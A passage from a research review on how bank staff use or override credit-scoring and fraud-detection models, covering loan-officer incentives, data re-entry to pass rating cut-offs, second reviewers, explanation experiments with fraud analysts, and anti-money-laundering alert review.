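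The researchers used two measures of algorithm aversion. One was whether the borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere, because they expect the model to judge such cases better than people do. The other was whether the officer asked for hard information that the model had already processed. To measure fatigue, they used the busiest hours of the day (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and working hours around national holidays.

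The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, so a value of 1 means 1,000 yuan on a loan of 100,000. The last two columns split the year at July 1, when the lender changed how it evaluated its officers. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment | +0.37 | +0.26 (n.s.) | +0.48 |
| Business prospects discussed | +0.22 | +0.02 (n.s.) | +0.47 |
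| Family support mentioned | +0.46 | +0.20 (n.s.) | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 (n.s.) |
| Hometown tie | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 (n.s.) |
| Remote customer officer | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Behind colleagues | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has other loans | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Repeat request for hard information | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
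| Busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 (n.s.) | −0.60 |
| Around holidays | −0.39 | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.85 |

Some of these effects were stronger when an officer overrode a rejection. In the December 2025 version, explaining a lawsuit added 1.07 points to the officer's contribution in an override, but had no significant effect when the model had recommended approval. A hometown tie lowered the contribution by 1.62 points in an override and made no significant difference otherwise. An officer who overrules a rejection has more opportunity both to use what she knows and to do somebody a favour.

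Chen, Dong and colleagues studied a related kind of favouritism at another lender in *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*. They found that giving loan officers an advisory credit score did not noticeably reduce the gap in how they treated local and non-local borrowers. The gap shrank substantially when an algorithm made the decision and officers could only adjust it, and their adjustments were modest.

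The list of useful soft information includes only favorable facts, presumably because officers rejected applicants when they learned something unfavorable. The list may also exaggerate how much the officers noticed. If an officer raised every credit limit by a quarter without reading anything, the officer would seem to add value with borrowers who repaid, because they would pay more interest, and to subtract value with borrowers who defaulted, because the lender would lose more. Anything that predicts repayment, such as helpful relatives, could then be mistaken for evidence of good judgment, and anything that predicts default for evidence of bad judgment.

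A borrower's other loans had one of the largest effects of any condition, but this effect is especially hard to interpret. In December 2025 the researchers treated other loans as a sign of a complex application that strained an officer's attention, and in 2026 as a sign of algorithm aversion. The estimate barely changed, from −1.39 to −1.47, and it fits both explanations equally well. It also fits the simpler explanation that indebted borrowers are riskier. Repeat requests for hard information are closer to distrust of the model, but their effect was no longer significant when the researchers tested all the conditions together.

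Chen and colleagues ran two other checks. In one, they assumed that customers would have borrowed as much as they actually did, up to the model's limit. In the other, they used the model's calculated profit to help predict the officers' actual profit, instead of subtracting one from the other.

Four effects remained significant at the 5% level in both checks. Explanations of lawsuits and odd cash flows still helped, while remote customer officers, falling behind colleagues and borrowers' other loans still hurt. Hometown ties had no effect in the second check. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results hold, but this is too strong for the fatigue findings, because neither measure of fatigue was significant in either check.

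Fatigue could still matter, since time of day is a crude measure of it. *Making Sense of Soft Information* found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* describes a better way to study workload, using data from a large Chinese bank where an algorithm assigns applications to officers. Officers' workloads there vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants, and timestamps show how long an officer spent on each of about 146,000 loans.

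Together, the twelve conditions explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a manager could not use them to predict whether a particular override will help.

### When the lender began to count defaults

When the lender brought officers back, it had no formal policy for evaluating them. It paid them a salary and a bonus, and officers who approved more loans were likely to get a larger bonus. From July 1, 2024, its evaluations gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

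Officers' knowledge of family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the harm from hometown ties and remote customer officers fell by more than three-quarters. This may be because officers looked harder for relevant facts and became less willing to do favours that might count against them later.

The effect of falling behind colleagues got worse, though. Officers who were behind still had a reason to rush, because the number of approvals still made up half of their evaluation, and they now had more to check on each loan. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the effects of aversion and fatigue grew because careful decisions demand more mental effort. But the increase around holidays was not statistically significant, and the fatigue results were already fragile.

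The reform applied to all the officers at once, so there is no comparison group. The officers had started only in 2023 and may have improved with practice. The loans also differ between the two periods. The sample has 11,375 loans from the first half of the year but only 7,115 from the second, probably because later loans had less time to finish. The second group therefore likely contains a larger share of loans that were short or that borrowers repaid early. Experiments that varied pay directly at other banks are better evidence on incentives.

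These estimates also don't show whether the lender made more money after July, because officers who feared being blamed for defaults may have turned away more good applicants.

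## Pay, targets and second reviewers: how incentives shape what staff do with a score

Studies at other banks isolate the effect of incentives better than the Zhejiang lender's 2024 reform does. One of them also found that staff can get around a score without overriding it.

### Entering the data again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1, the safest, to 24. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not overrule the rejection or add soft information, but could change the details and ask for a new rating.

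The bank's loan officers earned a fee for each loan, and their bonuses could reach 25% of their salary. Defaults did not reduce their pay. The average fee for a loan was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving a borrower's rating by one step, so their main incentive was to get applicants past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

The bank's main systems kept only the last version of each application, but one little-used risk-management system stored every attempt, or *scoring trial*. Officers were generally unaware of it. It held 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application. The table shows the trials for one loan of €4,000 on May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

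| Time | Monthly income (€) | Debts (€) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 p.m. | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:14 p.m. | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:15 p.m. | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer declined it |
| 4:15 p.m. | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Rejected by the system |
| 4:16 p.m. | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan made |

The officer seems to have tried a smaller reduction in the debts, found that it failed, and gone back to the figure that worked. Someone correcting a typing error would not need to do this.

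Many repeat trials were probably honest corrections, though, so Berg and colleagues used two tests to look for manipulation. The first used a change on January 1, 2009, when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' sales targets as they were. An applicant rated 12 would have passed in December and failed in January. If officers were only fixing mistakes, they should have made about as many trials for such applicants as before.

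| First rating | Average trials, cut-off at 14 | Average trials, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Trials rose sharply for applicants rated 12 to 14, who had just become ineligible, and fell for those rated 15, who were now further from passing.

The second test was a regression discontinuity, which compared applicants on either side of the cut-off in each period. Average trials jumped from 2.09 at a rating of 14 to 3.23 at 15 under the old rule, and the jump moved to between 11 and 12 under the new one. The researchers sorted applicants by their *first* rating to keep manipulation from distorting the comparison. An officer who expected a rejection could still have entered false figures from the start, but if this had been common, first ratings would have bunched on the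 passing side of the cut-off, and they did not.

Both of these patterns could arise without dishonesty if conscientious officers rechecked only the applications that failed. Honest corrections would make the ratings more accurate, so the resulting loans should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating. At the old cut-off of 14, however, 12.2% of loans with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. At the new cut-off of 11, the rates were 10.1% and 7.8%. For loans two steps safer than the cut-off, the number of trials made almost no difference to the default rate.

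Other details suggest manipulation. Defaults were more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they lowered an applicant's recorded costs or debts. Officers could lower costs or debts by leaving something out, but they needed a document to record a higher income.

About 16% of the applications that failed their first trial, or roughly 5,600, had passed by their last. None of them would have appeared in an override report because the bank allowed no overrides, so in its official records staff deferred to the model every time. The false entries also remain in the data that the bank might use to rebuild its model. A borrower who defaults with €23,000 of debts would be recorded as having €10,000, so the new model would underestimate how much debt matters.

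A bank can look for this manipulation by storing every trial and checking whether repeat trials cluster just beyond the cut-off. The check may be worthwhile. In the published version of their study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

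### Volume pay at a US bank

All the officers at the European bank had volume incentives, so the study can't show what they would have done on a fixed salary. In 2005, a large US bank had some loan officers on fixed salaries and others on volume incentives. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyzes more than 30,000 small-business loan applications that the bank's New England division received in 2004 and 2005.

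The bank cut the salaries of about half the division's loan officers by 20% and added a monthly bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The other officers stayed on salary. An officer's group depended on which of two personnel systems, left over from a merger, held her records. The assignment was not random, but in 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions.

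When paid by loan volume, officers made 31% more loans and the average loan grew by 15%. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. Applications did not measurably increase, so the officers were mostly approving a larger share of applicants. Some of the growth came from better service, since officers decided more than two weeks faster and fewer customers withdrew after approval.

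The officers also responded to the details of the bonus. It reset each month and paid more for each extra loan once an officer passed certain targets. Officers on volume pay were 2.7 percentage points more likely to approve an application in the second half of the month than in the first, and the resulting loans defaulted slightly more often. Salaried officers showed no such pattern.

Agarwal and Ben-David later revised both the size of the effect and their explanation of it. They put the rise in defaults at 24% in their 2017 version and in the published version of 2018. In the 2014 draft, volume pay nearly doubled the weight of officers' own opinions in approval decisions and reduced the weight of outside credit scores. Officers gave borderline applicants better risk ratings, which added no information about who would default. In the 2017 version, officers instead gave more weight to hard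 information and approved applicants who looked good on paper, ignoring unfavourable things they had learned about them.

In both accounts, volume pay led officers to use soft information badly, but the accounts differ on whether officers discounted the credit scores or relied on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that volume pay increases bad approvals, but poor evidence on whether it makes staff override scores more often.

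The 2017 version also reports that credit scores predicted defaults well for loans made by salaried officers but not for loans made by officers on volume pay. A default model that the researchers estimated also predicted poorly for the officers on volume pay, mainly on loans of unusual size. Staff can apparently make a model less reliable without falsifying anything, by lending amounts for which it has few past examples.

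To protect itself, the bank had let officers take part in the bonus scheme only if reviewers judged no more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Defaults still rose, and early in 2006 the bank took its risk managers' advice and put everyone back on salary.

Agarwal and Ben-David could not establish that the scheme lost money on average. They are more confident about the riskiest loans, which had a predicted default rate of 25–30%. The bank would have needed to charge 12 to 21 percentage points above its cost of funds to cover the expected losses on these loans, but their interest rate was only 2.2 points higher than that on the safest ones.

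### The same loan files under different contracts

Pay could affect both which customers loan officers pursue and how they judge them. To isolate judgment, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, gave old loan files to 206 officers from Indian commercial banks. The officers made 14,369 decisions on small-business loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The officers had no model to consult, so the experiment shows how pay affects their judgment but not how it affects overrides.

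The researchers randomly assigned a pay contract to each session of six files. The basic contract paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that had been repaid, nothing for approving one that had defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. An officer on these terms earns more on average by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, a threshold far too low for most lenders. A volume contract paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A stricter contract paid for good loans and penalised bad ones.

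Officers on the basic contract approved about 71% of applications. The volume contract raised this by around 8 percentage points, and the extra approvals included many loans that had gone bad. The stricter contract made officers 11 points less likely to approve a bad loan while barely reducing approvals overall. It raised the lender's profit by an estimated $149 to $176 per loan, on a median loan of about $6,400.

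Some of this improvement probably came from extra effort. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to open each further section of a file. They looked at about one more section under the stricter contract than under the basic one. The average was four sections.

Volume pay also made the loans seem safer to officers. Before deciding, each officer rated the applicant on 15 criteria, from the borrower's character to the accounts, and these ratings did not affect the officer's pay. Officers on the volume contract still rated the same files as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations. The difference reached 0.3 standard deviations under contracts that paid 50 or 100 rupees for a repaid loan and nothing otherwise.

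Cole and colleagues suggest that officers persuaded themselves the loans were sound because they wanted to approve them. The officers may equally have adjusted the form to match a decision they had already made. Either way, a bank that relied on its staff's ratings would think its loans were getting safer while they were getting riskier. If it fed those ratings into a credit model, the model's recommendations would contain the same error.

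Penalties for default are harder to use outside a laboratory, because a bank has to wait to see who defaults. When the researchers delayed payment by 90 days, the stricter contract no longer made officers read more of the file. The delay also reduced the harm from volume pay. Giving officers 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose through bad decisions, made little difference.

The sums were small, about one and a half times an officer's hourly wage per session, so the results may not apply to an annual bonus. But the delay is a problem for any lender that judges staff by defaults.

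### A score as a check on staff

Staff may try to defeat a score, but it can also make them work harder, because colleagues and managers can compare their judgment with it. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to very small businesses averaged less than $1,300.

A BancaMia loan officer visits the business and gathers the facts, sometimes by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee made up of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviews the application. If they can't decide, they refer the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

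Both choices are expensive for the bank but not for the committee. Members' bonuses depend on how many loans the branch makes, how large they are and how well borrowers repay, regardless of who made the decision. A committee can therefore pass its difficult cases upwards, and any resulting loans still count towards its members' bonuses.

In a four-month pilot that began in late 2010, the researchers randomly assigned applications at eight branches to three groups. For the first group, the committee saw no score. For the second, it saw a default-risk score before discussing the case. For the third, it made a provisional decision without the score, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards. The score used only information already in the file.

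Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. The score cut this to about 6%, and committees spent 16% longer on each case. The extra time went mainly to applications for larger loans, which were the hardest to decide.

In the third group, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before the committee saw the score, and committees almost never changed their minds afterwards. The information in the score can't explain that early increase, because committees didn't have it yet. Expecting to see the score seems to have led them to make better use of what they already knew.

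Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why. Before the scores, colleagues who hadn't visited a business found it hard to judge whether the officer who had visited had assessed it fairly. When a score was coming, a committee member who overstated the prospects of a friend's shop, or who wanted to send an easy case to the regional manager, might expect colleagues to notice. A score might also make a committee bolder, since members could point to it if the loan later failed.

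The design may also have contributed, because a committee could amend its provisional decision, and people may commit more readily to a decision they can change. Wang and colleagues' microloan experiment did not resolve a similar question.

Within the pilot, scores had no significant effect on defaults. But after about two months the committees had apparently learned to guess the scores, since they were deciding as many applications without a score as with one. The researchers therefore also compared the eight branches with similar branches outside the pilot, and found fewer defaults and higher profits in the pilot branches.

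Like the European bank's officers, BancaMia's staff supplied the facts behind the score, but the researchers found no sign that those facts became less reliable. The Colombian score was advisory, so officers gained less by nudging an applicant past a particular number, and their bonuses depended partly on repayment. Either difference could explain why the researchers found no manipulation, though the four-month pilot may have been too short for it to start.

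### A reviewer without sales targets

Many banks pay loan officers by volume and make a second employee responsible for rejecting applications. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied this arrangement using about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank from February 2008 to September 2011. The loan officers had volume incentives. The risk managers earned a fixed salary, worked in one central office and never spoke to borrowers. The bank blamed the risk managers if too many loans defaulted.

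The bank's system sorted applications by credit rating and by the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer ones on their own, but they needed a risk manager's consent for the riskier ones. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work. Nobody had budgeted for the repairs, which the couple's income would not have covered, and the risk manager refused the loan.

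At first, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than the property was worth. In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to applicants with weaker ratings who wanted to borrow most of the property's value. Berg compared the applications that newly needed review with those the change did not affect. The odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% more in the first group, and the drop came suddenly in May 2009.

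Berg also compared applicants just on either side of the new threshold. Among those borrowing 90–100% of the property's value, applicants rated 6 needed a review and those rated 5 did not. Of the loans to applicants rated 6, 2.5% defaulted, compared with 4.4% for those rated 5, even though a rating of 6 should have meant slightly more risk. Allowing for that difference in risk, Berg estimates that review cut the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points.

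Some loan officers apparently changed applicants' details to avoid the risk manager. Berg could see the first version of each application, and sorting applicants by that version reduced the effect only slightly, from 3.3 points to 2.9 in comparable estimates.

Reviewers can always cut defaults by refusing more people, so it matters whom they refuse. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose 5% of these applications would have ended in default without review, and 2.5% of the approved ones did. The refused applications would then have had a default rate of 15%. If review instead stopped a third of the loans, that rate would have been 10%. A third is closer to the difference in how many applications became loans with and without review.

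These are two-year figures, so they imply annual default rates of roughly 5% to 7.5%. The bank expected to recover about 70% of a defaulted loan and earned a margin of around 1% a year. The refused loans would therefore have lost more than they earned, so the risk managers were probably right to stop them, even though 85–90% of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Berg attributes the improvement to the risk managers' opposing incentives, comparing them to prosecutors who argue against a defence lawyer. Review helped just as much when the loan officer was experienced or when the applicant was an existing customer whom the officer might have favoured. But besides being paid differently from the loan officers, the risk managers specialized in risk, were at a distance from the borrower, and looked at a file that somebody else had already assessed. To isolate the effect of pay, a bank would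 have to give some of its reviewers sales targets too.

A second reviewer can also change what the first employee reports. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines 10,568 credit ratings that six Swiss banks gave small businesses from 2006 to 2013. A model combined each company's accounts with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The loan officer could then override the result. About three-quarters of the ratings also needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay did not depend on lending volume.

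Loan officers proposed more generous ratings when they knew that somebody would check them. Their answers and overrides raised the rating by an average of 0.28 steps on an eight-step scale when it needed approval, and by 0.06 steps when it did not. The credit officers who reviewed the ratings then lowered them by 0.12 steps on average, so reviewed ratings were still more inflated than unreviewed ones.

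Credit officers reversed about one override in six, but they seldom corrected for generous answers to the rating questions. Experienced loan officers apparently knew this and inflated ratings through their answers instead. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that review made the ratings more informative.

The Swiss banks did not assign review at random, and most of the comparison is between banks that required it and banks that did not. In the one bank with many reviewed and many unreviewed ratings, the effect was smaller and depended on whether the researchers controlled for officers' experience. This evidence is weaker than Berg's, but the two findings are compatible. A risk manager can see from the documents that a mortgage budget leaves out repairs, but a credit officer who has never met a company's managers has little basis for disputing a colleague's view that they are above average.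 In the second case, loan officers who answer honestly put their clients at a disadvantage, because the reviewer can't tell honest answers from inflated ones.

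## Fraud alerts: how analysts use model scores and explanations

A fraud analyst works through a queue of payments that a model has flagged, and has less time for each decision than a credit officer reviewing a colleague's written case for a company's rating. An alert may be useless within minutes if the money is moved again. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, counts an alert as expired if nobody reviews it in time. Fraud is also far rarer than default, so accuracy is a poor measure of an analyst's performance.

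Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. Analysts then receive 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. An analyst who dismisses every alert is right about 92% of the time but misses all 900 frauds the model caught.

If an alert is a recommendation to block the payment, clearing it is an override. Because 92% of the model's alerts are false, clearing alerts almost always improves accuracy. An analyst who cleared all 900 frauds and only 1,000 of the false alerts would still make fewer errors than one who blocked everything. A useful measure therefore has to count missed frauds and blocked customers separately and weigh each by its cost. That measure would still miss the 100 frauds the model didn't flag, which reach an analyst only if the card issuer's random checks pick them up.

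The queue is also long. At six minutes per alert, which *PixSim* assumes is typical, the 10,890 alerts would take about 1,090 hours.

### Three analysts and a score

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested how three professional fraud analysts used a model's output. The analysts judged 1,300 real payments to an online retailer from November 2019. All had middling scores from the retailer's model, meaning fraud was uncertain and staff would normally decide. The researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent.

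The analysts first saw only the transaction data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. In the second stage they also saw the model's score, and in the third they saw an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, with those that pointed to fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods for calculating how much each fact moved the score.

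| Analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |

Seeing the score made the analysts 15 seconds faster and 11 percentage points less accurate, which left their accuracy close to chance. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level that the researchers had chosen. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but that improvement was not significant. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no commercial reason to find that a score makes analysts worse.

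### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, retailer and model, but with new payments. Several of the Feedzai researchers worked on both experiments. The table lists the changes.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Effect of the change |
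|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, as in the real queue | Approving everything would now be 85% accurate |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost | Better accuracy no longer counted as success in itself |
| Choices | Accept or decline | Also escalate to a senior analyst | Showed that analysts escalated less when they saw the score |
| Comparison groups | Data, score | Also random and irrelevant explanations | Showed that fake explanations did about as well as real ones |
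| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Reduced the role of chance |
| Questions to analysts | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | Showed that confidence rose without better results |
| Interviews | None | All three analysts | Revealed what analysts wanted from explanations |

The researchers made all these changes at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each on the results, which were very different.

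| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Money lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 82% | 38% | 11% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With LIME | 83% | 39% | 8% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 81% | 41% | 12% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With random facts | 83% | 39% | 10% | 9.0% | 56 |
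| With irrelevant facts | 81% | 30% | 10% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score now raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not significantly reduce the money lost. The loss measure compares the revenue lost through wrong decisions with what the retailer would have earned from perfect ones. The researchers chose the measure's values partly from the retailer's data and partly by asking the analysts, according to a longer version of the paper (2022).

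If a $100 payment is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the retailer earns $100 now and an expected $300 from the customer's later purchases. If the analyst declines it, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, an expected loss of $80. If the payment is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the researchers put the cost at $300, which includes the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

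An analyst should decline any payment with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent (80 divided by 380), by the same break-even logic used earlier for loans. If the analyst's only goal were to be right as often as possible, the threshold would be 50%.

These values also explain why accuracy and money diverged. In 1,000 payments of $100 each, 150 would be fraudulent. At the rates in the table, seeing the score would cut wrong declines from about 159 to 102, saving about $4,600. But missed frauds would fall only from 77 to 76, so they would still cost the retailer about $23,000. The saving is small compared with the $340,000 that perfect decisions would have earned, and when payments vary widely in size, it is hard to distinguish from chance.

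Most of the gain in speed depends on how the researchers timed escalated payments. They assumed that a senior analyst always decides correctly but takes ten minutes, and they added that time to each escalated payment. The analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own decisions were only about six seconds faster.

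SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations slowed analysts by about 15 seconds compared with the score alone, and no explanation significantly improved any measure of their decisions. Lists of random facts, or of irrelevant ones such as the last digit of the card number, produced similar results. Yet analysts said they were sure of 27–36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone and 12% with neither. Asking staff whether they liked the explanations would therefore have misled a bank about their value.

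Explanations may have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught about 39% of frauds when they saw real explanations, compared with 49% when they saw only the score, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to confirm a difference of that size. The difference could also come from analysts growing more lenient as the experiment went on, since they approved 72% of payments in the first stage and about 86% in the last conditions.

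### What the disagreement implies for laboratory evidence

Applying the analysts' rates from the first experiment to a queue with 15% fraud shows how much of the disagreement comes from the share of fraud.

| Analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | Same rates, 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 72% | 82% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 79% | 82% |
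| With LIME | 59% | 80% | 83% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 78% | 81% |

With a realistic share of fraud, the analysts in the first experiment would no longer have been most accurate with data alone. The two experiments' results would then differ by no more than about three points in every condition except the score on its own, which still seems harmful in the first experiment and helpful in the second.

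Chance could explain much of that, since the first result is based on 200 payments. The artificial sample may also have misled the analysts. In their normal work, about 15% of payments with middling scores were fraudulent, but in the experiment half were. Analysts who read the scores as they had learned to would have approved too many fraudulent payments. This does not explain why they also declined more legitimate payments.

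The recalculation assumes that analysts would have behaved the same way with less fraud in the queue, which neither experiment tested. Both experiments also had only three analysts, who went through the stages in the same order.

Laboratory studies of overrides can therefore show the same model's score helping or hurting the same people, depending on which cases the researchers select and how they count errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan officers, for instance, earned the same bonus for avoiding either kind of error, whereas a lender loses different amounts from each. Before a bank applies such a result to its own staff, it should check that the study's mix of cases and the cost of each error resemble its own.

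The failure of explanations is harder to blame on an artificial design because it occurred in the more realistic experiment. Explanations helped microloan evaluators who had plenty of information, but they did not help the fraud analysts, who also had plenty. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up the same signals as the analysts, so its explanations gave them no new information. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to make the relevant data more prominent. They also pointed out that they get regular feedback on their mistakes in their real job but did not in the experiment.

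### How banks review money-laundering alerts

Banks also have to monitor payments for money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that over 98% of the alerts this monitoring produces can be false. It adds that laundering has no direct victim, so it can go undetected longer than card fraud, which cardholders often report. An analyst who wrongly clears a laundering alert may therefore never learn of the mistake.

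*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) cites estimates that about 5% of investigations lead to a report, and that the authorities investigate about 10% of reports. At those rates, 1,000 investigated alerts produce about 50 reports and five official investigations. The bank rarely learns how the official investigations end, so it mostly judges its analysts by whether other staff agree with them.

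Gerlings and Constantiou conducted 23 interviews at a European bank in 2020 and 2021. The bank ran payments through 70 to 100 fixed rules, and a model then scored some of the resulting alerts from 1 to 100. The bank tried two ways of using the score. In the first, the model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' work by about 20%. A separate team checked those alerts, but investigators never saw them. In the second, investigators handled every alert and saw whether the model rated it low, medium or high.

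One investigator said the visible score influenced their treatment of an alert "quite a bit". Another thought it might help some colleagues decide but could also bias them. An employee who assigns alerts did not know what a low score meant. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators risk putting little effort into low-scoring alerts, and suggest either hiding the score or explaining it better. Their interviews show that staff noticed the score's influence, but Gerlings and Constantiou did not measure whether it made decisions worse, and putting less effort into low-scoring alerts is sensible if the score is good.

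Managers can affect the outcome more than any analyst, because they decide how many alerts staff see. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) documented an extreme case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank. The bank capped its system's alerts at the number that about 30 investigators could handle. To test the limits, it had investigators review samples of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. In the year to November 2011, about half of those transactions required a suspicious activity report.

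If half the cases just below the line deserve a report, the line is too high. U.S. Bank stopped the tests in April 2012 but kept the limits. A later review of part of the period led it to file more than 2,000 late reports, on transactions worth over $700 million, and FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million. The investigators' decisions would not have revealed the problem, because they could not override the model on alerts it never sent them. Testing below the line takes little effort and also works for fraud queues.

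### Whether false alarms lead staff to dismiss true ones

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many false ones. The problem is more severe in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

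Direct evidence of alert fatigue among bank analysts is scarce, although it seems obvious that they would suffer from it. The closest experiment involved practising auditors, who check companies' accounts. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied how often an analytic tool's warnings proved false. Auditors showed less scepticism when the tool gave more false alarms. Consistently rewarding scepticism increased it, but only when false alarms were less common.

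Who built the tool may matter as well. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes another experiment, in which auditors followed up on fewer warnings when they had not helped develop the test. Fraud analysts nearly always use models that someone else built.

Analysts can be right to pay less attention to unreliable alerts. Suppose checking an alert properly costs $10 and prevents a $200 loss if the alert is true. The check is worthwhile if one alert in ten is true, but not if only one in 50 is. Skimming is reasonable in the second case, even though some frauds will get through. Fatigue is a problem only if analysts miss more fraud than this calculation justifies, for instance because they keep skimming after the model improves.

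Reviewers have cleared real backlogs carelessly, but the evidence does not show why. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS, 2023) found that unreviewed alerts had overwhelmed the compliance system of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, by the end of 2021. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the regulator's order put the backlog at over 100,000 alerts and reported that Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to clear it. An audit firm later examined about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half failed its quality check. Frequent false alarms could have made the contractors careless, but pressure to finish and poor supervision would explain the failures equally well. The failed checks also show only that the reviews were inadequate, so many of those alerts may still have been false.

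To measure alert fatigue in a bank, researchers would need to plant known frauds in analysts' queues and vary the number of false alerts around them. No published study appears to have done this. *PixSim* could find no public source even for how long an analyst spends on an alert, and had to assume how accurate reviews are. Its simulated analysts refuse 85% of payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those that a fraudster has talked the customer into making, and nobody outside the banks can check either number.

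### Language models that explain or investigate alerts

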